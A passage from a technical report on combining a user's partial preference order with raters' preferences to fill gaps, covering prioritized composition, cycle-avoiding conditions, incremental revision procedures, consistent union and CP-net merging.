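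Andréka and colleagues proved that the lexicographic rule is the only way of combining preference relations that satisfies certain natural conditions, similar to Arrow's. *Priority Product Update as Social Choice* (2007) contains a related theorem for two preorders, which uses five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Permutation invariance | Renaming the options makes no other difference |
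| Locality | The result for a pair depends only on how the sources compare that pair |
| Abstentions | If one source has a tie, the other source decides |
| Closed agenda | The result is always the position of one of the sources |
| Overruling | If one source's position ever prevails over the other's, it always does |

The only rules that satisfy all five are the lexicographic rule with the user first and the same rule with the raters first. On a pair x and y, each source can prefer x, prefer y, have a tie or have a gap, so the proof goes through the two sources' 16 combinations. Abstentions and agreement settle ten of these. In the other six the sources disagree, for example when one prefers x and the other prefers y or has a gap. Closed agenda requires one source to win each disagreement, and overruling requires the same source to win all of them.

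Under the theorem, a tie in the user's order thus leaves the decision to the raters, while a gap can override their preference. This is suitable when the user has refused to compare two options, but not when the user was never asked about them.

### Prioritized composition

Chomicki (2002), in *Preference Queries*, designed prioritized composition for databases, where a preference order selects the best entries from a table. The rule uses only strict preferences:

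x beats y if and only if x >ᵤ y, or the user does not have y >ᵤ x and the raters have x >ᵣ y.

Chomicki calls two options "indifferent" whenever neither is preferred to the other, so the rule treats ties and gaps alike.

In one of Chomicki's examples, three shops sell the same book. LowestPrices charges $13.50, BooksForLess $14.75 and Quality Books $18.80. The lower-priority order ranks cheaper copies higher, while the higher-priority order only ranks BooksForLess above LowestPrices. Their composition ranks BooksForLess first, LowestPrices second and Quality Books third, so a search for the best copy returns the one at $14.75.

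Changing one price can make the method fail. If Quality Books had charged $14, the order by price would be LowestPrices, Quality Books, BooksForLess. BooksForLess would still beat LowestPrices because of the preference with priority, while LowestPrices would beat Quality Books on price, and Quality Books would beat BooksForLess on price. Each copy would lose to another, so a search for an unbeaten copy would return nothing.

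If software records every gap in the user's and raters' orders as a tie and then applies the lexicographic rule, the result has the same strict preferences as prioritized composition. This is because x ≥ᵤ y then means "the user does not strictly prefer y to x", and likewise for the raters. The lexicographic formula therefore makes x strictly better than y exactly when the user prefers x, or when the user prefers neither and the raters prefer x.

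However, recording gaps as ties can make the user's relation intransitive. For example, if the user has stated a > b and has not compared c with either, c is recorded as tied with both. The proof that the lexicographic rule gives a transitive result assumes transitive inputs, so it does not cover such cases. Chomicki notes that prioritized composition does not preserve transitivity and therefore falls outside the family that Andréka and colleagues characterised.

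### A cycle among three items

Suppose that the user has stated a > b and that the raters rank b above c and c above a, and therefore b above a. Prioritized composition settles each pair separately:

| Pair | User | Raters | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a > b | b > a | a > b |
| b and c | gap | b > c | b > c |
| c and a | gap | c > a | c > a |

The composition drops the raters' b > a but keeps their b > c and c > a, which together imply b > a. Taking the transitive closure therefore restores b > a, reversing the user's only stated preference, a > b. The assistant's repaired ranking was also a prioritized composition and failed preservation in the same way.

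Without the transitive closure, the composition still contains the cycle and can also lack comparisons that should follow from those it has. If the user has stated only a > b and the raters only b > c, the composition contains both of these but not a > c.

The chance of a cycle grows with the number of options. Suppose the user has stated only a > b, and the raters have a full ranking of n options that puts b above a. If some option c lies between them, the composition contains the cycle a > b > c > a. If b and a are adjacent, the composition just swaps them, and the result is still a ranking. If all rankings with b above a were equally likely, the probability of a cycle would be 1 − 2/n, which is one third for three options, half for four and four fifths for ten. Real raters may contradict the user mostly over options that they rank close together, which would make cycles rarer than this.

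The user can sometimes remove the cycle by stating one more preference. The table shows the effect of two additions that Chomicki considers, with the raters still ranking the options b, c, a:

| The user has stated | What the composition keeps from the raters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a > b | b > c and c > a | Cycle |
| a > b and c > b | c > a | c, a, b |
| a > b and a > c | b > c | a, b, c |

In each of the last two rows, the extra statement contradicts one of the raters' two remaining comparisons, so the composition drops that comparison and the cycle disappears. The extra statement also makes the user's order a weak order, with two items on one level and the third on a different level.

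A developer can give several groups of raters different priorities, for example by ranking the user above friends and friends above strangers. Chomicki shows that prioritized composition is associative, so the developer can start by composing either the user's order with the friends' or the friends' with the strangers'. The result is guaranteed to be the same only if the developer does not take the transitive closure between steps. Suppose the user has stated a > b, friends prefer b to c, and strangers prefer c to a. Composing all three orders gives the cycle a > b > c > a. If the developer takes the closure after adding the friends' preference, a > c enters the order and overrules the strangers' c > a.

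### A cycle among four items

A cycle can also arise when the user and the raters never disagree about a pair. Suppose that the user has stated a > b and c > d, while the raters prefer b to c and d to a. Nobody has contradicted anybody, so prioritized composition keeps all four comparisons:

a > b > c > d > a

The closure reverses both of the user's statements. The chain b > c > d > a puts b above a, and the chain d > a > b > c puts d above c. Software that compares the raters' preferences with the user's one pair at a time would find nothing to correct.

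Either of the raters' comparisons can be added alone without conflict. Adding only b > c gives the ranking a, b, c, d, and adding only d > a gives c, d, a, b. But once b > c is added, the closure contains a > d, which contradicts the raters' d > a. Checking each new comparison against the closure so far would prevent the cycle, and the next section develops this check into a repair method. Merged CP-nets can contain the same kind of cycle, with conditional preferences as its links.

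### Conditions that prevent cycles

Chomicki's *Database Querying under Changing Preferences* gives conditions under which these cycles cannot occur. The conditions use *interval orders*, a class between weak orders and strict partial orders. An interval order is a strict partial order in which, whenever x > y and z > w, at least one of x > w and z > y also holds.

The name comes from picturing each option in such an order as an interval on a line, for example a range of plausible values. One option ranks above another when its whole interval lies higher. Suppose x ranks above y and z ranks above w. If the bottom of x's interval is at least as high as the bottom of z's, then x also ranks above w. Otherwise, z also ranks above y.

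Every weak order is an interval order. The order a > b with c left open is an interval order but not a weak order. The four-item example, where the user has stated only a > b and c > d, is not an interval order because it includes neither a > d nor c > b. Scores with a threshold also could not reproduce this pattern. Of the 219 strict partial orders on four items, 75 are weak orders and 207 are interval orders. The other 12 each consist of two comparisons with no item in common.

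Chomicki also distinguishes kinds of conflict. A *0-conflict* is a pair on which the user and the raters have opposite preferences, x >ᵤ y and y >ᵣ x. A *1-conflict* is a pair with x >ᵤ y for which the raters have a chain

y >ᵣ s₁ >ᵣ … >ᵣ sₖ >ᵣ x

through at least one other option, where the user does not reverse any link of the chain. Two orders are 0-compatible if they have no 0-conflicts. The raters' order is 1-compatible with the user's if there are no 1-conflicts.

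If the raters' order is transitive, their chain from y to x implies y >ᵣ x, so every 1-conflict is also a 0-conflict. But if the raters rank the options b, a, c and the user has stated a > b, there is a 0-conflict and no 1-conflict, and the composition is the ranking a, b, c. Prioritized composition drops the raters' y > x in both kinds of conflict. This resolves a 0-conflict that is not also a 1-conflict, but in a 1-conflict the chain remains, and the closure puts y > x back.

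Chomicki's three main theorems, with the user's order as the one that has priority, are:

| Theorem | Conditions on the orders | Conflicts excluded | Strict partial order guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | One is an interval order, the other a strict partial order | 0-conflicts | Closure of the composition |
| 4.2 | The user's is an interval order, the raters' a strict partial order | 1-conflicts | Closure of the composition |
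| 4.3 | The user's is a weak order, the raters' a strict partial order | None | The composition itself |

Theorem 4.1 excludes all direct disagreement, so the composition is simply the union of the two orders. Chomicki's proof considers a shortest cycle in this union. Its links must alternate between the user and the raters, since transitivity would shorten two successive links from the same source. Suppose it has four links:

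x >ᵤ y >ᵣ z >ᵤ w >ᵣ x

If the user's order is an interval order, x >ᵤ y and z >ᵤ w imply either x >ᵤ w or z >ᵤ y. The raters rank w above x and y above z, so either possibility is a 0-conflict, which the theorem excludes. Longer cycles can be shortened in the same way. The same argument works if the raters' order is the interval order.

If one of the orders is a weak order and the raters never contradict a preference the user has stated, the union is already transitive (Theorem 4.1). Scores always produce a weak order, so when the raters' preferences come from scores, the four-item cycle is impossible unless the raters contradict the user somewhere. Avoiding every contradiction becomes harder as the user states more preferences.

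Theorem 4.2 allows some contradictions, but excluding 1-conflicts is enough to exclude cycles. A shortest cycle in the composition cannot contain two separate links from the user, because the interval condition would again provide a shortcut. The cycle therefore contains one link from the user, x >ᵤ y, and a chain of the raters' comparisons from y back to x. The composition kept every link of the chain, so the user did not reverse any of them, and the pair is a 1-conflict.

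Each of the two small examples violates one condition of this theorem and satisfies the other. In the three-item example, the user's order is an interval order, but a > b is a 1-conflict with the raters' chain b > c > a. In the four-item example, the user's order is not an interval order, but there is no 1-conflict because the raters have no chain from b to a or from d to c.

Excluding 1-conflicts is necessary, since any 1-conflict produces a cycle. The interval condition is sufficient but not necessary. In an example from Chomicki, one order ranks newer cars above older ones of the same make, and another ranks a VW above a car of any other make from the same year. Neither is an interval order, yet the closure of their union has no cycle. The closure ranks a VW above every car of another make that is no newer than the VW. Where the theorems do not apply, a developer can still check for cycles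 directly.

### Where transitive silence matters

Theorem 4.3 is the strongest of the three because it lets the raters contradict the user without restriction and needs no closure. Its proof depends on the negative transitivity of weak orders, which means that if x is not above y and y is not above z, then x is not above z. For strict partial orders, this is equivalent to the defining condition of weak orders, that if x is unranked against y and y against z, then x is unranked against z.

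To prove that the composition is transitive, suppose that x beats y and y beats z. Chomicki considers four cases:

1. If both comparisons come from the user, then x >ᵤ z because the user's order is transitive.
2. If x >ᵤ y comes from the user and y >ᵣ z from the raters, the user either has y above z or leaves them unranked. In a weak order, both possibilities give x >ᵤ z, because an option that beats y also beats everything on the same level as y.
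3. If x >ᵣ y comes from the raters and y >ᵤ z from the user, the mirror image of this argument gives x >ᵤ z.
4. If both comparisons come from the raters, then x >ᵣ z because their order is transitive. The composition keeps x >ᵣ z unless the user has z >ᵤ x. The user has neither z above y nor y above x, so negative transitivity rules out z >ᵤ x.

The proof fails in the fourth case for the three-item cycle. With x = b, y = c and z = a, the raters have b > c and c > a, and the user has left both pairs open. The user has stated a > b, so the composition drops the raters' b > a but keeps the two comparisons that imply it. If leaving pairs open were transitive, the user would also have left a and b open, and the composition could keep b > a.

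The second case depends on the same property. Suppose the user prefers a to b but has not compared c with either, and the raters prefer b to c. The user's order does not imply a > c. If the raters also have no preference between a and c, the transitive closure can add the missing comparison, a > c. If they prefer c to a, merging produces the three-item cycle again.

Users sometimes supply weak orders, for example by giving every option one to five stars, which sorts the options into levels. Prioritized composition then uses the raters only to order options with equal stars. The lexicographic rule does the same if software records equal stars as ties. Chomicki also shows that composing two weak orders gives a weak order, so if the raters provide scores too, the merged order ranks the options in levels.

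Adding the two sets of scores together is less reliable. Chomicki proves that any weighted sum with positive weights represents the merged order if the user's scores and the raters' never put a pair in opposite orders. When they do, the result depends on the weights. If the user's score for x is 0.01 higher than for y, and the raters' score for x is 5 lower, the user's weight must be more than 500 times the raters' for x to come first. Some weight is always large enough for a finite list of options, but there may be no such weight for an infinite one. Chomicki's example is the points of a plane, ranked by their first coordinate and then, where those are equal, by their second, which is an order that no numerical score can represent.

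The converse of Theorem 4.3 also holds: prioritized composition avoids cycles with every possible reference order only if the user's order is a weak order, meaning that the user has sorted all the options into levels. If the user's order is not a weak order, being unranked against another option is not a transitive relation, so there are options x, y and z with x >ᵤ y and z unranked against both. Raters who prefer y to z and z to x then produce a cycle.

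Another rule that settles each pair separately would not do better, because prioritized composition is the only such rule that follows the user wherever they have a preference and the raters everywhere else. To fill gaps for other users without risking a reversal, a developer must be willing to leave out some of the raters' comparisons, even on pairs where the user has expressed no preference.

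## Adding the raters' comparisons one at a time

Haret and Wallner build the merged order by starting with the user's statements and adding the raters' comparisons in stages, leaving out those that would complete a cycle. One use they suggest is letting a user add a few preferences to the order in which a web page already lists items.

The procedure takes the user's strict partial order, a complete ranking from the raters, and a ranking of the raters' *direct comparisons* by how important each is to keep. Direct comparisons are those between neighbours in the raters' ranking. For example, the ranking b, c, a, d has the direct comparisons b > c, c > a and a > d. The importance ranking may contain ties, so it sorts the direct comparisons into levels.

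1. Start with everything the user stated.
2. Combine the two orders, and add each comparison that lies on no cycle in the combination.
3. Take the most important level of direct comparisons. Add those that do lie on a cycle in the combination, unless this would create a cycle in the merged order, in which case skip them all.
4. Repeat step 3 for each lower level.

In symbols, let U be the user's order, A the comparisons on no cycle, K the direct comparisons on a cycle, and Lᵢ the direct comparisons on level i. Writing ⁺ for the transitive closure, the procedure computes

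M₀ = (U ∪ A)⁺

Mᵢ = (Mᵢ₋₁ ∪ (Lᵢ ∩ K))⁺ if this has no cycle, and Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

In Haret and Wallner's example, the existing ranking is 1 > 2 > 3 > 4 and the new comparison is 3 > 1. The comparison 1 > 2 is the most important to keep, followed by 2 > 3 and 3 > 4, which are equally important.

| Stage | Comparisons considered | Outcome | Merged order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 > 1 | Kept | 3 > 1 |
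| On no cycle | 1 > 4, 2 > 4, 3 > 4 | Added | 3 > 1 > 4 and 2 > 4 |
| Level 1 | 1 > 2 | Added | 3, 1, 2, 4 |
| Level 2 | 2 > 3 | Skipped, because 3 > 1 > 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

If 2 > 3 were more important than 1 > 2, the result would be 2, 3, 1, 4. If the two comparisons were equally important, the procedure would skip both and leave 2 unranked against 1 and 3.

The position of item 4 depends on which comparisons step 2 covers. Haret and Wallner's formal definition covers only those between neighbours, but their example also adds 1 > 4 and 2 > 4. With neighbours alone, 4 would be below 3 but unranked against 1 and 2. Haret and Wallner's 2022 version of the theory, *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, defines step 2 for all the comparisons in the existing ranking.

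The procedure always keeps the user's order, because it starts with that order, never removes anything and never creates a cycle. Steps 3 and 4 check for cycles directly. Step 2 cannot create one, since the comparisons it adds lie on no cycle and the user's comparisons contain none. The merged order therefore reverses nothing the user stated, by the earlier lemma on preservation.

For the assistant, the candidates are the two orders that discrimin found, a > b > c > d and c > a > b > d. The procedure picks the first if b > c is more important than c > a, and the second if c > a is more important.

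### Postulates for a coherent choice

Haret and Wallner don't say which comparisons a rule should keep, only that its choices should fit together. Let R be the raters' ranking, and let R ▷ U be the result of merging it with the user's order U. They propose four postulates:

| Postulate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| P1 | R ▷ U is a strict partial order, and is the closure of U plus some of the direct comparisons in R |
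| P2 | R ▷ U contains every comparison on no cycle |
| P3 | R ▷ (U₁ ∪ U₂)⁺ is contained in ((R ▷ U₁) ∪ U₂)⁺ |
| P4 | If ((R ▷ U₁) ∪ U₂)⁺ has no cycle, it is contained in R ▷ (U₁ ∪ U₂)⁺ |

P1 includes the success postulate and also prevents a rule from adding unsupported comparisons. If the raters rank 1 > 2 > 3 and the user states 3 > 1, a rule may not return just 3 > 1 and 3 > 2. Nobody stated 3 > 2, and it follows only if the rule also keeps 1 > 2.

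P3 and P4 concern a user who makes statements in two batches, U₁ and U₂. If U₂ is compatible with the result of merging U₁, adding U₂ to that result should give the same order as merging everything at once.

The procedure can violate P3. Suppose the raters rank 1, 2, 3, 4, with 1 > 2 the most important comparison and 3 > 4 the least. If the user states 4 > 1, the procedure keeps 1 > 2 and 2 > 3, skips 3 > 4 and returns 4, 1, 2, 3. If the user also states 3 > 1, the procedure has to skip 2 > 3. It can then add 3 > 4, and it returns 3, 4, 1, 2. The merged order now includes 3 > 4, although adding 3 > 1 to the earlier result would not have produced that comparison.

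Haret and Wallner exclude such cases with a condition called *coordination*. Consider any set of direct comparisons that lie on a cycle with U₁, and that U₁ and U₂ together neither imply nor reverse. U₁ and U₂ are coordinated if every such set that can be added to U₁ without creating a cycle can also be added to U₁ and U₂ together without creating one. In the example, 1 > 2 and 2 > 3 can be added to 4 > 1 without creating a cycle, but they form one once the user adds 3 > 1. Haret and Wallner state in Theorem 1 that the procedure satisfies P3 and P4 if and only if the two instalments are coordinated.

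A counterexample derived here shows that coordination is not enough. Suppose the raters rank 1, 2, 3, with 1 > 2 more important than 2 > 3, and the user states 3 > 1 and then 2 > 1. The user's statements are coordinated, because the only direct comparison still open, 2 > 3, fits with both. Merging both at once gives 2, 3, 1. Merging only 3 > 1 gives 3, 1, 2, and adding 2 > 1 to that ranking creates a cycle between 1 and 2 but does not produce 2 > 3, so P3 fails. The corresponding postulate for beliefs holds automatically in such a case because a contradiction implies every sentence, whereas a cycle does not imply every comparison.

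The 2022 version replaces P3 and P4 with an axiom that applies only when the later statements are consistent with the earlier result. Either way, software should store the user's statements and redo the merge whenever the user adds one, because updating the previous result can give a different answer.

In their representation theorem, Haret and Wallner show that any rule satisfying the four postulates for coordinated instalments is their procedure with some importance ranking. They recover that ranking by giving the rule pairs of comparisons that it cannot both keep. To compare 1 > 2 with 3 > 4 in the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, they suppose that the user states 2 > 3 and 4 > 1. This is the four-item cycle again, with the user and the raters supplying alternate links. If the rule keeps 1 > 2 and drops 3 > 4, then 1 > 2 is more important, and if it drops both, the two are equally important.

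### What the two rankings cost

Raters often compare only some of the options, but the procedure requires a complete ranking of the options it takes from them. A developer who fills in the missing comparisons can change the result. In the four-item cycle, the user has stated a > b and c > d, and the raters have stated only b > c and d > a. The ranking b, d, c, a agrees with both of the raters' comparisons, but its direct comparisons are b > d, d > c and c > a. The user's c > d rules out d > c. Combined with the user's comparisons, the other two give the order c, a, b, d, whatever their relative importance, provided there are no ties. This order reverses both of the raters' comparisons and keeps two that the developer filled in.

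Considering only neighbours in the raters' ranking can also leave a pair unranked unnecessarily. Suppose the raters rank a, b, c, d, the user states c > a and d > b, and the raters' comparisons, from most to least important, are a > b, b > c and c > d. The procedure adds a > b, skips b > c and adds c > d. This puts c first and b last but doesn't rank a against d, even though the raters prefer a to d and adding that comparison would create no cycle. The example contradicts a proposition in the 2022 paper that an importance ranking without ties always produces a complete order.

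The developer can avoid both problems by using linear merging on all the comparisons the raters made, taking them in order of importance and skipping any that would create a cycle. This version accepts any partial order from the raters. It also orders every pair that a rater compared, because it skips x > y only when the merged order already contains y > x. Haret and Wallner mention partial orders and rankings of all comparisons as directions for future work.

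The developer still needs an importance ranking. Haret and Wallner offer two simple ones. The first treats all direct comparisons as equally important, which for the assistant leaves c unranked against a and b. The second favours comparisons nearer the top of the existing ranking, which gives a, b, c, d. They also suggest that importance could reflect how intensely someone holds each preference, but this is harder to apply to a ranking pooled from many people.

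A developer could also add comparisons in order of how many raters agree with them. If 80 of 100 raters prefer b to c and 60 prefer c to a, b > c would go in first. This resembles *ranked pairs*, a voting method that Brill and Fischer describe in *The Price of Neutrality for the Ranked Pairs Method*. The method takes pairs in order, largest majority first, and follows the majority on each pair unless that would create a cycle, in which case it adds the reverse comparison. For gap-filling, the developer would add the user's statements before any of the pairs.

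Adding strong majorities first can still produce an odd result. Suppose the user has stated only a > b and the raters' pooled ranking is b, c, d, a, with the largest majorities for d > a and b > c. Adding these two to a > b gives the order d, a, b, c. This puts d above c, although the raters prefer c to d and the user hasn't mentioned either. The order also reverses four of the raters' six comparisons, when reversing three would have been enough to respect the user's preference.

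A developer could instead look for the merged order that reverses the fewest comparisons. In this example, three orders tie: a, b, c, d; c, a, b, d; and c, d, a, b. In *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences*, Rauer, Basu and colleagues (2026) study the related problem of removing as few statements as possible from a group of agents' conditional preferences so that no cycles remain. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly, and give an example with two equally small solutions. Their method treats all agents alike, so a developer would also have to prevent it from removing the user's statements.

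### Why equal treatment leaves gaps open

In the four-item cycle, no rule can preserve the user's statements, avoid cycles and fill every gap where the raters have an unopposed preference. Filling both gaps creates the cycle, and dropping a > b or c > d to break it would violate preservation. Either of the raters' comparisons is compatible with the user's on its own, but the following derivation shows that a rule that treats the items symmetrically cannot add just one.

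Brill and Fischer call a voting method *neutral* if renaming the options in everyone's preferences renames them in the same way in the result. Swap a with c and b with d:

| Source | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| User | a > b and c > d | c > d and a > b |
| Raters | b > c and d > a | d > a and b > c |

The swap leaves the input unchanged, so if a neutral rule returns a single order, the swap must leave that order unchanged too. If the merged order contains b > c, it must also contain d > a, and these form a cycle with the user's statements. A neutral rule that preserves the user's order and avoids cycles must therefore drop both of the raters' comparisons.

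It cannot rank a against c or b against d either, because the swap would reverse the comparison. This leaves two possible results. One is the user's order alone. The other adds a > d and c > b, which puts a and c above b and d, but both additions contradict the raters.

A complete ranking from the raters would avoid this problem. Swapping a with c and b with d turns the ranking a, b, c, d into c, d, a, b, which is a different input, so a neutral rule can favour one comparison because of its position. Haret and Wallner's procedure can therefore prefer the comparison nearer the top without favouring any item by name. The swap also changes the input when the comparisons have unequal support, for example when 80 raters support b > c and 60 support d > a.

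When the evidence is symmetric, a rule can fill a gap with a fixed tie-break, such as alphabetical order, but it is then no longer neutral. Alternatively, it can return both a, b, c, d and c, d, a, b. Brill and Fischer note that the original version of ranked pairs does this, returning every ranking that some tie-break would produce. They prove that finding one of these rankings is easy, but deciding whether a particular option comes first in any of them is NP-complete.

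### Withholding contested comparisons

The prioritized consistent union leaves out contested comparisons instead of choosing among them. It requires neither a complete ranking from the raters nor an importance ranking. Rademaker, De Baets and De Meyer (2008), in *Informative Combination of Multiple Partial Order Relations*, implement it with three lists:

- *Necessary* comparisons are those the user made.
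- *Tentative* comparisons are the user's plus all those from the raters that do not reverse one of the user's.
- *Forbidden* comparisons are the reverses of everything the user stated, and the reverses of the raters' comparisons except where the user stated them.

The algorithm finds chains of tentative comparisons that imply a forbidden one and removes every comparison in those chains except the necessary ones. Preservation follows because the algorithm never removes the user's comparisons, and their reverses are always forbidden.

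In an example from Rademaker and colleagues, the source with priority has a > b and the other has b > c and c > a. Together, b > c and c > a imply b > a, which contradicts a > b, so the algorithm withholds both and returns only a > b. In the assistant example, it returns a > b and also keeps d below the other three answers. Haret and Wallner's procedure gives the same order when b > c and c > a are tied. In the four-item cycle, the algorithm withholds both of the raters' comparisons, as the symmetry argument requires.

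Rademaker and colleagues also consider forbidding only the reverses of the user's comparisons, but they reject this version because it can produce a cycle when the lower-priority data contain one. For example, if the pooled raters have supplied both a > b and b > a, and the user has not compared a and b, both comparisons would enter the merged order.

De Baets and Rademaker (2012) extend the method to more general kinds of preference in *Consistent union and prioritized consistent union*. They show that the operation, like prioritized composition, is associative, but not if a closing operation follows each merger. A developer who merges several groups of raters should therefore keep the three lists until all the groups are merged.

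The version without priorities, the *consistent union*, is a poor way to pool the raters themselves. Rademaker and colleagues want repeated copies of the same order not to change the result. If 99 raters prefer b to c and one prefers c to b, the consistent union forbids both comparisons and leaves the pair open. Majority opinion can count only if the developer first pools the raters by another method.

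### Choosing arbitrarily or leaving a gap

An arbitrary choice between two comparisons can also settle other pairs. In the four-item cycle, choosing between b > c and d > a decides all four pairs that the user left open, including a and c, which nobody has compared. If 61 raters support b > c and 60 support d > a, two raters changing their minds could reverse all four pairs.

Choosing at random between two conflicting comparisons with equal support is also at least as likely to be wrong as right. If a user has stated a > b and c > d, and their preferences are transitive, then b > c and d > a cannot both be true. When the evidence for them is equally strong, neither can have a probability above one half. This argument does not hold when the evidence is clearly unequal. A developer could then add the better-supported comparison, and withhold both only when their support is nearly equal.

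Leaving the gap open also shows the developer what to ask the user. In the four-item cycle, one question about b and c settles the order. If the user prefers b, the order is a, b, c, d. If the user prefers c, the raters' d > a no longer creates a cycle, and adding it gives c, d, a, b. A refusal to compare b and c is also useful, because the software can record it and stop trying to fill that gap.

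The drawback of waiting depends on what the assistant has to do. If it needs to show only one answer, it can show either a or c, since both are unbeaten. If it has to list all four answers before the user replies, it can use one of the possible rankings for that list and still store the four pairs as open. The user's next statement can then conflict only with comparisons that somebody made, not with the outcome of a tie-break.

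## An algorithm for filling gaps in a conditional preference network

The methods described so far compare options directly. When a user's preferences are in a CP-net, a developer can instead fill gaps in its tables, and one new row may rank hundreds of pairs of outcomes. Henckens and colleagues present their algorithm for this as an alternative to voting, the more common way to combine several people's CP-nets, because the result of a vote can conflict with the user's own preferences.

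### Voting over CP-nets

Rossi, Venable and Walsh (2004), in *mCP nets*, keep each person's CP-net separate and let the networks vote on pairs of outcomes. In their opening example, three friends are coming to dinner. Alice and Carol prefer fish to beef, and Bob prefers beef to fish. Three of the voting rules give these results:

| Rule | When x beats y | Fish or beef |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | Everyone prefers x or is indifferent, and at least one person prefers x | Unranked |
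| Majority | More people prefer x than prefer y or find the two incomparable, taken together | Fish |
| Max | More people prefer x than prefer y, and more prefer x than find the two incomparable | Fish |

If Bob is the user and the others are raters, the majority and max rules reverse his preference. Under the Pareto rule, one opponent is enough to block a comparison, so the rule never reverses anyone's preference, but it drops Bob's. Rossi, Venable and Walsh, in *Aggregating preferences cannot be fair*, call someone a *weak dictator* if the result may omit that person's strict preferences but never reverses them. The Pareto rule makes everyone a weak dictator, but inclusion requires the user to be a full dictator.

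Voting can also fail when a developer uses it only to pool the raters. Rossi and colleagues state that each of their rules leaves at least one outcome unbeaten. They reason that the rules never rank the same two outcomes in both directions, but this excludes only cycles of two outcomes. A counterexample derived for this report uses a feature with three values. If three raters rank the values x > y > z, y > z > x and z > x > y, then two prefer x to y, two prefer y to z and two prefer z to x. Every value therefore loses to another under both the majority and max rules.

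More recently, *Approximation Algorithms for Preference Aggregation Using CP-Nets* (Ali, Yang and Zilles, 2024) looked for the single consensus network that disagrees with people's own networks on the fewest *swaps* in total. A swap is a pair of outcomes that differ in only one feature. The best network follows the majority on each swap, so a user who disagrees with two raters is outvoted here too. It can also be very large. In one family of cases with n features, n − 1 people each make the same feature depend on a different parent. Their tables for that feature have 2(n − 1) rows altogether, but the best consensus table has 2ⁿ⁻¹. With eleven features, that is 20 rows compared with 1,024.

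A quicker method is to choose the best of the tables people supplied. *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets* (Ali, Ogundare and colleagues, 2025) proves that when no feature has more than one parent, this method produces at most 4/3 times the minimum number of disagreements. Both papers assume that everyone's tables are complete, so they address conflicts between people but not gaps.

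### Counting the user twice

Henckens and colleagues suggest that voting could imitate priority if two of three voters had the user's network and the third had the reference network. But they say that voting rules usually require all voters to rank the same features and values, and that duplicating the user's network saves no computation. Whether the method fills any gaps depends on how the voting rule handles pairs that a user has not ranked.

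Rossi and colleagues treat a person who has not ranked a feature as indifferent to its values, provided that none of that person's other preferences depend on it, and they leave indifferent people out of the count. Haret and colleagues use the same names for slightly different rules. Their majority rule requires more than half of all the networks, and a network that does not rank two outcomes counts as finding them incomparable. The table shows what happens when the rater prefers x:

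| The user's view of x and y | Votes, with the user counted twice | Majority and max rules |
|---|---|---|
| y better | 1 for x, 2 for y | y better |
| Indifferent | 1 for x, 2 not counted | x better |
| Incomparable | 1 for x, 2 for incomparability | Unranked |

The lexicographic rule gives exactly these results. Under Haret and colleagues' rules, every gap belongs in the bottom row of the table, so the merged order is the user's own. Under Rossi and colleagues' rules, a feature the user has never ranked belongs in the middle row, and the rater's preference fills the gap. But if the user has ranked some values of a feature and left two unranked, those two count as incomparable and the gap stays open.

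Adding raters does not help fill the gaps in the user's preferences. With k raters, the user needs k + 1 copies to be sure of winning every majority vote. Where the user finds two outcomes incomparable, those copies still outnumber the raters, even if all the raters agree.

Haret and colleagues also define a *rank* rule, which can reverse the user's preference even when the user counts twice. An outcome's rank in one person's order is the length of the longest chain from it up to an unbeaten outcome, and the outcome with the lowest total rank comes first. Suppose the user has stated only a > b and the rater ranks b, c, d, a. Then a has rank 0 in the user's order and 3 in the rater's, while b has rank 1 in the user's order and 0 in the rater's. Counting the user twice, the totals are 3 for a and 2 for b, so b comes before a.

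### Copying rows from the reference network

Henckens and colleagues therefore treat the two networks differently. One use they suggest is for a listener who wants to adopt a music broadcaster's preferences wherever these do not override her own. Their algorithm, *asymmetric merging*, has four steps:

1. **Unfold both networks.** Replace each row with several rows, one for each combination of values of all the other features. If the only other feature has values x₁ and x₂, the unconditional preference y₁ > y₂ becomes two rows, one for x₁ and one for x₂.
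2. **Add missing features.** Give the user's network an empty table for each feature that only the reference network has.
3. **Merge each reference row.** If the user has no row with the same condition, or has not ranked any of the values in the reference row, copy the whole row. This is a *complete merge*. If the user has a row with the same condition and some of the same values, keep it and insert only the values it lacks. This is a *partial merge*.
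4. **Fold the result.** Where rows agree under every condition, replace them with a single unconditional row.

Suppose the user prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and white wine to red with fish soup, but has not said which wine they prefer with vegetable soup. The reference network ranks vegetable soup above fish soup and red wine above white with either soup, and it includes a dessert that the user's network lacks.

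| Feature | User | Reference | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | fish > vegetable | vegetable > fish | fish > vegetable |
| Wine with fish soup | white > red | red > white | white > red |
| Wine with vegetable soup | gap | red > white | red > white |
| Dessert | not in the network | cake > fruit | cake > fruit |

The algorithm unfolds the reference preference for red wine into four rows, one for each combination of soup and dessert. The user has no rows for the two combinations with vegetable soup, so the algorithm copies the reference rows. For the two with fish soup, the user's rows already contain both wines, so it inserts nothing. Folding then removes dessert from the conditions because dessert does not affect the wine preference.

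The order of the first two steps matters. Henckens and colleagues unfold the networks before adding the missing features. If software followed this order literally, the conditions in the user's soup rows would include only wine, while those in the reference rows would include wine and dessert. No conditions would match, so a complete merge would copy "vegetable > fish" for every combination of wine and dessert, contradicting the user. Adding the features first and then unfolding over the combined set avoids this.

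When the features are added first, the user's preference for fish soup applies whichever dessert comes with it. The algorithm would therefore reject a reference row that ranks vegetable soup higher only when the dessert is cake. Applying the preference to every dessert follows from the all-else-equal reading of the table, but a user who has never thought about dessert may not have meant it.

### Inserting new values into a row

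Partial merges matter only for features with three or more values, since a row for a two-valued feature already contains both. The algorithm takes each value that the user's row lacks and looks for a position that agrees with the reference row. In Henckens and colleagues' Example 3, the two rows share the condition b₁:

- User: a₁ > a₂ > a₃
- Reference: a₅ > a₃ > a₄ > a₁ > a₂

The user's row lacks a₅ and a₄, which the algorithm considers in turn:

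| New value | Reference row puts it below | Reference row puts it above | User's row afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₅ | nothing | a₁, a₂, a₃ | a₅ > a₁ > a₂ > a₃ |
| a₄ | a₅, a₃ | a₁, a₂ | a₅ > a₁ > a₂ > a₃ |

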